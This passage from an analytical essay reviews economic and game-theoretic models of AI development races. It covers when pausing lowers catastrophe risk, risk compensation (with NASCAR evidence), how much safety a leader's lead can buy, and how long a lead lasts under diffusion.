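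At the start of Gan's scenario, the state hazard is 0.00235 a month and the hazard ahead is 1.39, equal to about 590 months at that starting rate, so a pause easily passes the test. It stops passing at about month 15.9 of the 18. The paper's equations imply that about two-thirds of the total hazard still lies ahead at that point, but the system already in use now has a state hazard of about 8 percent a month, so pausing adds more risk than it removes.

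What the developer does during the pause also matters, because faster learning lowers the bar:

| Use of computing power during the pause | Learning compared with the usual rate | Danger that must lie ahead, in months of present hazard | Pause stops paying at month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.5 times | 23.2 | 14.8 |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 1 times | 11.6 | 15.9 |
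| Capability research switches to safety research | 2.16 times | 5.4 | 16.7 |

The test's answer doesn't depend on the overall level of danger. Someone who thinks AI is a tenth as dangerous as in the scenario would divide both A and h by ten and reach the same answer, though the pause would reduce the risk by much less. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is could therefore agree about when a pause would reduce the danger, as long as they agree about how fast researchers learn and when most of the danger comes.

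The result of the test also doesn't depend on the length of the pause. If pausing for one month is worthwhile, so is pausing for the next, because learning lowers A and h in the same proportion. So the test can justify starting a pause but can't show when to end it. The reason to resume has to come from other considerations, such as the benefits of better AI, the risk that a rival catches up, or dangers that AI could help prevent.

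Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, uses dangers of this last kind to work out when to stop waiting. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from deployment faster than the risk from other threats accumulates. Suppose the risk of deploying a superintelligent system falls each year by 10 percent of its current level, and other threats carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the deployment risk falls to about 1 percent. That would take a very long time if the risk started near the 75 percent in Gan's scenario.

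### What growing computing power changes

The pause test assumes that the developer resumes at its old pace. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so a developer that returns to full effort after a year's pause moves faster than before. If it paused at the start, it finishes only 5.2 months late.

Moving faster after the pause reduces the time spent with each of the more dangerous systems. In the scenario, because of this effect, a year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it. A similar pause beginning after month 12.8 raises the probability, because the system in use while the developer waits is already too dangerous.

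The faster pace also removes much of the time for learning. At the usual rate, a full year of extra knowledge would cut the hazard of the final step to 36 percent of its original value. A developer that finishes only 5.2 months late gains 5.2 months of extra knowledge, which cuts the hazard to about 64 percent, before counting any change in the step hazard from moving faster.

Gan's choice to make the step hazard proportional to speed also matters. If rushing through several advances together is more dangerous than making them one at a time, the burst after a pause could add risk. A developer could avoid this by limiting its capability research when it resumes. In the scenario, after a year's pause, an eighth of its computing power would be enough to keep to the original pace, leaving the rest for safety research or customers.

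### A follower that learns more slowly

The discussion so far has compared a developer with the same developer after a delay. A different developer that arrives later may have learned less in the meantime than the delayed one would have. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a country that starts six months behind the leader, and assumes that this country builds safety knowledge at half the leader's rate.

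Another illustration, which simplifies Gan's model by keeping the lag constant, shows when such a follower is safer than the leader was at the same capability. Suppose both start with no safety knowledge at month 0, and the follower stays L months behind and gains safety knowledge at a fraction r of the leader's rate, where r is less than 1. Because the lag is constant, the follower passes through each capability level at the same speed as the leader did, so they differ only in how much safety knowledge they have when they reach it.

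If the leader reaches some capability at month t, it has σt of safety knowledge. The follower gets there at month t + L with rσ(t + L). The follower has more knowledge, and is therefore safer, only if

t < rL/(1 − r)

With a lag of six months and learning at half the leader's rate, this is month 6. The follower is safer at capabilities the leader reached before then and more dangerous at all later ones:

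| Leader reaches the capability | Follower reaches it | Leader's safety learning | Follower's safety learning, in months at the leader's rate | Follower's hazard compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | Month 8 | 2 months | 4 months | 16% lower |
| Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months | 6 months | Equal |
| Month 12 | Month 18 | 12 months | 9 months | 29% higher |
| Month 18 | Month 24 | 18 months | 12 months | 68% higher |

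The six-month lag gives the follower extra time to learn, but the leader learns faster and soon makes up the difference. On the full-speed path in Gan's scenario, the leader covers only about a tenth of the capability range in the first six months, and that tenth accounts for about 3 percent of its total hazard. This follower is therefore safer only in that first tenth and less safe in the rest of the range, where nearly all the danger lies. To be at least as safe throughout the 18 months, it would have to learn at least three-quarters as fast as the leader. If it learned as fast as the leader, the six extra months would make its hazard about 40 percent lower at every capability.

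Catching up through speed alone makes a follower less safe relative to the leader, because the follower gives up its only advantage, extra time. With a lag of three months instead of six, the same slow learner is safer only at capabilities the leader reached before month 3. In the race model, catching up made the laggard safer because it meant acquiring knowledge.

The fraction r depends on what spreads from leader to follower. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress in capability comes from the leader's discoveries, while the follower's safety learning is fixed at half the leader's rate. Real followers might learn safety faster than that if leaders published their safety methods, or more slowly if they copied only finished systems.

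### When only stronger systems can teach

Reaching a capability later is safer if people keep learning about safety in the meantime, what they learn carries over to stronger systems, most of the danger is still to come, and the developer that gets there later has that knowledge.

One serious objection is that some safety problems may appear only in stronger systems. Testers get little practice at catching deception from a system that can't deceive them. If the important problems are like this, researchers who delay building stronger systems will learn little from the extra time, and some of what they learn won't apply to those systems.

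*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests milder versions of this worry. In one, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, because stronger systems are more useful to study or better at helping with the research. In another, half of what researchers learn at the start stops being useful by the end. Gan looks for the best time to begin a one-year pause in which the computing power for capability research goes to safety research instead. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in every case.

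| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause comes at the start | Risk if it comes at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Losing half of the early knowledge roughly doubles the risk that remains after the pause. Moving the pause to a better date never lowers the risk by more than about 3 percentage points. Even if developers can learn much more from stronger systems, an early pause keeps most of its value in these examples, because early knowledge protects the developer for longer.

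A stronger form of the objection is that people can learn nothing relevant from weaker systems. A pause below the level where learning begins would then fail the test, since σ would be zero. In Gan's scenario, this mistake would directly add little risk, because the first system is not very dangerous. If development afterwards followed its original path, a wasted year at the start would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 75.7 percent.

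Losing the year itself could matter much more. Gan assumes that a leading country could stop for about twelve months before its rival caught up, so a leader that used those months too early would have none left when there was something to learn. If developers can learn what they need only from stronger systems, they should save their time until they have those systems. This is a reason to doubt very early pauses, but not to go at full speed throughout.

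Waiting for better systems to study helps only up to a point, because more capable systems are also more dangerous to keep. In the scenario, capability passes the halfway point at about month 15. Less than a month later, an ordinary pause no longer lowers risk if research productivity is constant. More productive research would extend the period in which a pause helps. Studying a strong system under tight restrictions before customers can use it might also extend that period, because the restrictions should lower the hazard during the pause. Gan's law doesn't include this option, because it makes the state hazard depend only on how capable the system is and how much researchers know.

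## Why a safer technology may be used more aggressively

A developer that has learned to run its system more safely can switch to a more powerful one and accept the same level of risk as before. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. Compensation can cancel some or all of a safety gain, or even exceed it, so that a safer technology causes more disasters.

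### A single developer without rivals

Risk compensation doesn't require competition. The essay *Notes on Risk Compensation* considers a single AI lab choosing the capability, C, of the system it deploys. C is measured by how much the lab values that capability, and S is the amount of safety work that other people have already done. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The lab's payoff is zero in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe.

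The lab does best on average by choosing C = S − k, or by deploying nothing if S is below k. If k is zero, capability rises by the same amount as safety work, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 63 percent however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, which seems the more normal attitude, extra safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The table sets k at 1, and its last two columns also assume that capability beyond 3 is no use to the lab.

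| Safety work | Capability chosen, no upper limit | Chance of catastrophe | Capability chosen, upper limit of 3 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 3 | 26% |
| 30 | 29 | 62% | 3 | 10% |

With an upper limit, the risk rises and then falls as the technology gets safer. The essay compares this to aircraft. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because passengers would gain very little from flying more recklessly.

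The result also depends on the kind of safety work. In the formula, doubling S lets the lab double C at the same risk, so safety work makes higher capability less risky. Work that mainly makes moderately capable systems safer would instead give the lab a reason to stay with those systems.

### Proposition 1

Rivalry gives players a second reason to use the stronger version, since a player that holds back may lose. In Proposition 1, Stafford and colleagues examine what happens in their race model when going to the limit becomes safer and everything else, including the players' knowledge, stays the same.

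They illustrate it with a chart of a race that starts with one player ahead. Enmity is 0.3, so each player considers losing about a third as bad as a shared disaster. The leader's weaker version, one level below its limit, has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster on each attempt. The chart shows how the players behave at different levels of risk from going to the limit:

- Below about 17 percent, both players always go to their limit.
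- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits and the leader uses its weaker version, but both go to their limit if they become tied.
- Above about 20 percent, the leader waits too, and the players use the weaker version if they become tied.

The leader stops at 20 percent because it now expects a tie to be fairly safe. It has less to fear from the laggard catching up, so it can wait for complete mastery even though its own weaker version is no more dangerous than before.

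A second chart sets enmity at 0.6. The overall risks below follow from the model's rules and the inputs of the two charts.

| Chance of disaster per attempt at the limit | Overall risk at enmity 0.3 | Overall risk at enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 32% | 4% | 11% |
| 40% | 4% | 8% |

If researchers cut the danger of going to the limit from 25 to 10 percent, the overall risk at the lower enmity rises from 4 to 11 percent, because players who were waiting now rush. At the higher enmity, it falls from 27 to 11 percent, because the players were already going to their limit and couldn't become more reckless. Safety research is therefore more likely to raise the overall risk among moderate rivals than among bitter ones, although bitter rivals never run a lower overall risk than moderate ones in this model.

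Stafford and colleagues prove the proposition for players who start out tied. The result requires the weaker version to be safe enough and its chance of leaving the contest undecided to be in a middle range. In numerical calculations, they find the same pattern when one player is ahead. With the first chart's inputs, tied players use the weaker version as long as going to the limit is dangerous enough, and the overall risk is 9 percent. If the danger per attempt at the limit falls to 20 percent, they switch to going to the limit, and the overall risk rises to 21 percent. The race becomes safer than it was at the start only when the danger per attempt falls below about 8 percent.

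A small safety advance can therefore increase risk even when a large one would reduce it. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial progress on safety might persuade governments to field them while the risk was still substantial. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they are good enough to make a large difference.

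They also suggest making the less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over the riskier one. In the tied case where going to the limit carries a 20 percent risk, suppose researchers cut the weaker version's risk from 5 to 2 percent. Each player now prefers the weaker version if it expects the other to use it too, and the overall risk falls from 21 to 3.5 percent. The main claim is about this kind of improvement, but the rivals choose the weaker version here only because nobody has made the stronger one safer at the same time. In practice, the same research will often make both versions safer.

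### Developers who are already going as far as they can

Companies can respond to a safety improvement by pushing performance further only if they have room to do so. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model in which AI companies choose from a range of performance levels. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with them, describes a "performance boundary" beyond which further improvement is prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety may already be at this boundary. In that case, a safety improvement always reduces risk, because the companies have no practical way to convert it into performance.

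Companies that care somewhat about safety stay below the boundary, and a small safety improvement may only encourage them to move closer to it. In Modeling Cooperation's example, safety advances don't improve overall safety until safety is cheap enough for the companies to reach the boundary. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research also moves the boundary outwards, which would allow some compensation even at the boundary.

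Modeling Cooperation are much more doubtful that a safety improvement could raise total risk. In their model, this happens only if the improvement works equally well at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decides who wins. They call both assumptions quite restrictive and think the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice.

That seems to conflict with Proposition 1, where reversals happen easily. The difference is probably partly because players in the race model have only a few versions to choose from. A tiny change in safety can make a player switch from the weaker version to the stronger one, which causes a jump in risk. A company that can adjust performance gradually is more likely to give up a safety gain bit by bit. But the race model may be the better guide for real decisions that are all-or-nothing, such as whether to let a weapon fire without human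 approval.

A commenter on *Notes on Risk Compensation* objected that today's AI developers aren't holding back much out of concern for safety, so safety work would do little to make them more aggressive. The respondent largely agreed about current systems but predicted that this would change. If a future system offered enormous benefits along with a serious chance of catastrophe, its developer might hold back a great deal, and a safety advance could then remove much of that restraint.

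### How much of the gain rivals give back

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models rivals who each decide how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but if any rival loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The danger therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions any rival chooses. A rival with tighter restrictions could loosen them to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding danger. So in any equilibrium where no rival randomises, all of them choose the same level of restriction, and the most reckless rival determines which levels can be sustained.

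In Polborn's numerical example, the probability of catastrophe rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. Suppose there are two rivals, and the one keener to win would accept at most a 1-percentage-point rise in the chance of catastrophe for a 10-point rise in its chance of winning. Polborn's formula gives a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if extra power is moderately decisive in the contest, and 42 percent if it is ten times as decisive. Two rivals are the worst case, because a slight advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more. These figures don't depend on how steeply the danger rises. If research made every level of restriction half as dangerous, the rivals would loosen restrictions twice as much and face the same risk as before, unless they ran out of restrictions to remove.

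The result assumes that loosening restrictions is free. If going further costs money, rivals who value winning much less may stay behind, as Polborn acknowledges. Every developer in the model also faces the same threshold, so none can be safer than another at the same capability. The model describes the pressure on a careful developer well, but it leaves out the advantage that better knowledge is supposed to bring.

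Gan finds a smaller effect among three AI labs racing for a commercial prize. Learning a quarter more from each month of safety research than in the main scenario would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs didn't speed up. But they respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, this response cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. Gan assumes that every lab keeps spending the same share of its computing power on safety, so the estimate leaves out any temptation to cut that spending.

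Safety progress can also make rivals more patient. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the safety threshold rises faster, firms have more reason to keep pace with it rather than race. A firm that waits presumably gives up less when the threshold will soon catch up. The improvement in Proposition 1, by contrast, makes rushing safer without making waiting more attractive. But racing remains an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

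### Cheaper computing power

Developers can also gain ability without learning anything about safety, for instance when computing power gets cheaper. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. More capable systems may need more safety work to reach the same level of safety, and the effect of cheaper computing power depends on how much more they need.

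In one case that Jensen and colleagues consider, performance grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. If performance stays fixed, the odds of avoiding disaster likewise grow with the square root of the computing power spent on safety. Suppose a developer with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster doubles both kinds of spending. If each 1 percent of extra performance lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by about 0.5 percent, the risk falls to 8.5 percent. If the figure is 1.5 percent, the risk rises to 11.7 percent. The risk stays at 10 percent if the figure is 1 percent. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold in the equilibrium between identical rivals, where cheaper computing power improves safety if the figure is below 1 percent and harms it if the figure is above.

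Subsidising computing power for only one developer has a less predictable effect. A large enough subsidy makes the race as safe as one likes, because rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can make things worse. When the trade-off between safety and performance is fairly steep, it is better to help the more productive developer, because narrowing the gap encourages both to cut corners. Catching up has the opposite effect in the race model because the laggard there gains knowledge that makes its existing capability safer, whereas the subsidised laggard gains resources. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of inputs but did not prove them in general.

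### What racing drivers did with safer cars

Risk compensation is easier to measure in stock-car racing than on ordinary roads, where differences in weather, traffic laws and drivers make it hard to isolate the effect of a safer car. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, similar cars race on the same tracks and safety equipment is compulsory. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) uses NASCAR race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 to test whether drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer.

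Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that when cars became 10 percent safer, reckless driving rose by about 2 percent, too little to increase injuries. If injuries rise in proportion to recklessness, drivers kept about four-fifths of the safety gain. NASCAR's later history fits this. After the driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash in 2001, the sport cushioned its track walls and strengthened its seats. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) reported that over the next five years accidents became more frequent, but injuries fell and no one died in about 3,000 crashes in competition.

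Other researchers have found much larger effects. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a 2011 study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average, which would be complete compensation. On ordinary roads, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips. Many other road safety studies have found little or no compensation. Some of them may have missed it because drivers take time to notice that their cars are safer and to change their habits.

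The best general guess seems to be that riskier behavior offsets only part of a safety improvement, but this may be optimistic for AI. An AI developer would share the harm from a catastrophe with everyone else, unlike a racing driver, who is the person most likely to be hurt in their own crash. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews, who lacked the drivers' new protection, at greater risk.

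### Whether a developer takes the lower risk

Risk compensation is a serious problem for the argument that catching up makes a laggard safer. A laggard that has caught up is expected to be cautious because it has capability to spare, but a rival or a large enough prize would tempt it to use that spare capability.

A developer that knows more can still get the same performance at lower risk. Whether it chooses to depends on how much a stronger version would improve its chance of winning, how bad it thinks losing would be, and whether anything else, such as a rule capping capability, limits it.

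## What a careful leader can achieve while rivals continue

Caution makes a leader's own system less likely to cause a disaster, but it usually also slows the leader down or reduces the system's performance, which gives any less careful rivals a better chance of winning. Total risk falls if much of the danger came from the leader and no rival takes its place.

### How much safety a lead can buy

In the race model where the highest score always wins, a team can use its lead to be safer and still win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives each team a fixed ability to build AI and lets it choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. Enmity, e, means the same as in the race model of Stafford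 and colleagues. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader's ability exceeds the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which makes winning worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is therefore the most safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If Δ is at least e, the leader can be completely safe. With an enmity e of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.2 leaves a 60 percent chance, and if the teams are level, disaster is certain.

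A leader that insists on more safety than this loses the race, but total risk may still fall. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which neither team wants to change its choice. Suppose instead that the leader commits itself first and the laggard then responds, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2. The model's rules then give these results:

| Leader's safety level | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
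|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Leader | 0.40 | 60% |
| Just above 0.40 | Laggard | About 0.20 | About 80% |
| 0.60 | Laggard | About 0.40 | About 60% |
| 0.80 | Laggard | About 0.60 | About 40% |
| 1.00 | Laggard | About 0.80 | About 20% |

The leader's worst choice here is to be only a little more careful, because the laggard then has to reduce its own safety to a very low level to overtake a leader that still neglects some precautions. If the leader is completely careful, it also loses, but the laggard can win while being fairly careful itself.

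This depends on a commitment that the laggard can see and the leader can't take back. Otherwise the leader would trim its safety slightly to regain the lead, the laggard would respond by trimming its own, and the leader would end up back at 0.40. It also depends on the laggard cutting safety no more than it has to, which is unlikely if it can't tell how far behind it is.

### Why the models disagree about close races

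In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a laggard that catches up never makes the race safer, whereas Stafford and colleagues find that it often does when enmity is high. Both groups accept that a developer with more knowledge can get the same performance at lower risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, for example, if two teams have the same score, the one with 0.2 more ability also has 0.2 more safety.

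The disagreement comes partly from different assumptions about whether a laggard can win or cause a disaster while it is behind. If it can't, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, making it safer has no benefit.

The models also differ in how much a small advantage is worth. When the highest score always wins, two tied teams have a reason to keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other until none is left. In the main example in Stafford and colleagues' model, tied players held back because the stronger version hardly improved their chance of winning.

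Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, make this second difference adjustable. Two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, and the first wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The decisiveness of the race, m, measures how strongly performance determines who wins. A performance advantage of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning when m is 5 and an 88 percent chance when m is 20. As m approaches infinity, the better performer always wins and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. As m approaches zero, cutting corners no longer improves a state's chance of winning, so both states choose full safety however close they are.

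Emery-Xu and colleagues use the first atomic bomb as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and they became more willing to trade safety for speed. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so it's hard to attribute the change to decisiveness alone.

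The race becomes more dangerous in the model when the loser's carelessness also contributes to the risk, because each state then benefits less from its own safety work and the loser is usually the less careful of the two.

A close race is likely to be dangerous where a slightly better product wins nearly everything and only the winner can do great harm. Catching up is more likely to lower risk where laggards can do serious damage with inferior systems and a stronger system adds little to the chance of winning. AI companies may well face a mix of the two situations.

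### What rivals know about each other

A lead can discourage a rival only if the rival knows about it. But Armstrong and colleagues find that information often makes the race more dangerous. For two teams that consider losing as bad as a disaster, with abilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own ability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows both. If the teams consider losing half as bad as a disaster and abilities range from 0 to 0.5, the risk is 50 percent with no knowledge, 78 percent with private knowledge and 67 percent with full knowledge. Full knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest.

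Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the mixed result by two opposing effects. Rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, because the leader is unlikely to be overtaken. Rivals that learn they are close cut safety sharply. When luck matters a lot, the first effect is stronger, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In their simulations with an enmity of 0.9, this reverses when decisiveness reaches about 6.

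Their historical examples show both effects. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority in the American satellite programme. The launch revealed how close the rivals were and made him hurry, and the first American satellite followed four months later. The missile race of the same period shows what can happen when a leader doesn't know it is ahead. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had a large lead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built rapidly in response. When it learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. These cases show how information changed the pace of the work, but they are much weaker evidence about how it changed safety.

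If this is right, a careful leader should reveal a large lead and hide a small one. Hiding it may not work for long, because a rival that understands the strategy will infer from silence that the lead is small.

### A leader that pauses while the follower races

In both of these models, each side chooses only once, but real developers watch each other for years and can slow down or speed up in response. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can do this. In their model, the danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above a steadily rising safety threshold.

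Danger depends only on the more capable firm's position, so a follower adds none while it is catching up. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower therefore always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, which may be zero, and then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level, they wait for the threshold if necessary and then advance together at its speed. The leader loses its lead but doesn't fall behind, because the follower also slows down when it draws level.

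Whether firms will do this depends on how the danger compares with the profit from racing. Let g be the speed of the threshold, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of capability it adds and shrinks at rate β for each unit its rival adds. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), so pacing costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) in growth. If the rival is going to race regardless, a firm that paces alone loses (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the two costs are 0.5 and 1, and they divide the possible hazards into three regions:

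- If the hazard of racing is below 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. Either firm would gain by racing even if the other kept to the threshold.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leader slows down if it expects the follower to do the same on drawing level.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. A leader at the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

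The hazard in this comparison is an average that accounts for the danger rising during the race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard. Real companies disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a rival that thinks the hazard is low would race even when a more worried company would pace itself.

A leader can also become cautious too late. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader does better to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger and lost growth.

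Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm deploys a model some time after building it, and that its progress becomes visible, earns profits and creates danger only at deployment. During this delay, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival can respond. Pacing fails in the lowest region however short the delay, survives any delay in the highest region, and survives delays up to a maximum in the region between them. If the hazard is constant above the threshold and the other numbers are those used above (with a discount rate of 3), this maximum is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies, such as the testing group METR, could help by revealing progress before deployment.

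The finding that close rivals are safer when they know less applies to a single choice, where learning that a rival is close can only encourage a developer to cut corners. Over a longer race, the same information lets developers see that a rival has kept its side of the bargain. A careful leader probably gains from openness if it can respond to what it sees, but loses if the race is about to end.

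### A laggard that takes advantage of the pause

A follower may also refuse to slow down. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They identify four situations:

- Both states pause, because they dread a catastrophe more than they value winning.
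- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to do so.
- The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion".

In the last case, the frontrunner fears a catastrophe and expects to win even if it is careful. The laggard sees a chance to overtake and doesn't fear a catastrophe enough to give up that chance.

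An example with invented chances of winning shows how this can happen. Suppose the frontrunner wins 90 percent of the time if both states make the same choice, and 75 percent of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and it does so 15 percent of the time if the winner raced and never if the winner paused. If the laggard races, the frontrunner gets 0.75 − 0.0375C by pausing and 0.765 − 0.15C by racing, so it prefers to pause when C is above about 0.13. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard gets 0.2125 − 0.0375C by racing and 0.1 by pausing, so it races when C is below 3. When C is between these values, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard takes advantage by racing.

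Even if the laggard keeps racing, a pause by the frontrunner lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 percent to just under 4 percent, because a careful frontrunner usually wins. The downside is political, since the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10 to 25 percent.

With these chances of winning, the pause would raise the risk of catastrophe only if the laggard's system had a more than 90 percent chance of causing one, compared with 15 percent for a frontrunner that races. If pausing reduced the frontrunner's chance of winning to 50 percent, the threshold for the laggard's system would be only about 34 percent. So the worry that a cautious leader will lose to someone less careful is most serious when the leader's margin is small and the laggard is far more reckless. Roussel and colleagues give every racing state the same 15 percent risk, so their model can't represent a more reckless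 laggard.

### How long a lead lasts

How much a pause weakens the leader's position depends on how quickly the follower closes the gap. In Gan's model of rival countries, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's discoveries. Each month, its own research adds a fixed amount, a, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the remaining gap.

Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀. The follower's speed is then a + δG, where G is the remaining gap. Closing the gap slows diffusion, so the follower's speed falls by the fraction δ each month and after t months is (a + δG₀)e^(−δt). The follower draws level when diffusion has faded to nothing and its speed has fallen to a. Setting the expression equal to a and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

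T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

The number u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the lead is six months, meaning that the follower would need six months to cover the gap at its current speed. If u is about 3.9, diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress and closes about 13 percent of the remaining gap each month. After six months, 31 percent of the gap is left. By then the follower has slowed to less than half its original speed and needs another six months to draw level, so the six-month lead lasts twelve months.

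The length of a pause depends heavily on diffusion. With no diffusion, the same lead would allow a pause of six months. If diffusion supplied half of the follower's progress, the pause could last about eight months, and if it supplied 94 percent, about eighteen. The AI Futures Project judged that a lead of four to eight months would allow a pause of roughly a year. Gan calculated how much diffusion that would require, but didn't measure the actual share.

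A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in this example is a fifth of the leader's original speed. But slowing down shortens any pause it could take later. At half speed, the gap shrinks towards 37 percent of its original size, and the leader could then stop for only about seven months before the follower caught up.

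### Restraint by one lab

Even a leader with time to be careful might make little difference, because its rivals' systems are dangerous too. Gan's model of three competing AI labs shows how large this problem can be. The labs are equally matched, so none is a leader, and each contributes a third of the danger when they all move at the same speed. If all three move at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is again 75 percent.

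If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the probability falls to 57 percent. If all three labs do so under a common rule, it falls to 6 percent. One lab acting alone therefore achieves only about 27 percent of the reduction that the rule achieves. It also achieves much less than all three labs would under a milder limit. If one lab cuts its research to 5 percent of its computing power, the probability falls to 65 percent, compared with 40 percent if all three do the same.

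In Gan's example, when one lab almost stops, its rivals slow down too, cutting capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The model's equations imply that if they had stayed at 50 percent, the probability of catastrophe would have been about 61 percent instead of 57. But when the prize for winning is small compared with what each lab would keep anyway, a little restraint by one lab can make its rivals go faster.

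In the model, a lab is unlikely to slow down voluntarily. A racing lab will accept another month's delay only if it removes at least 0.083 of total hazard, the value of a month at full speed. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the same delay for a reduction of as little as 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the prize to a rival, which a common rule removes because all the labs arrive together. Gan finds that publishing all capability findings at once would slow the labs as much as the rule.

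### When domestic caution raises global risk

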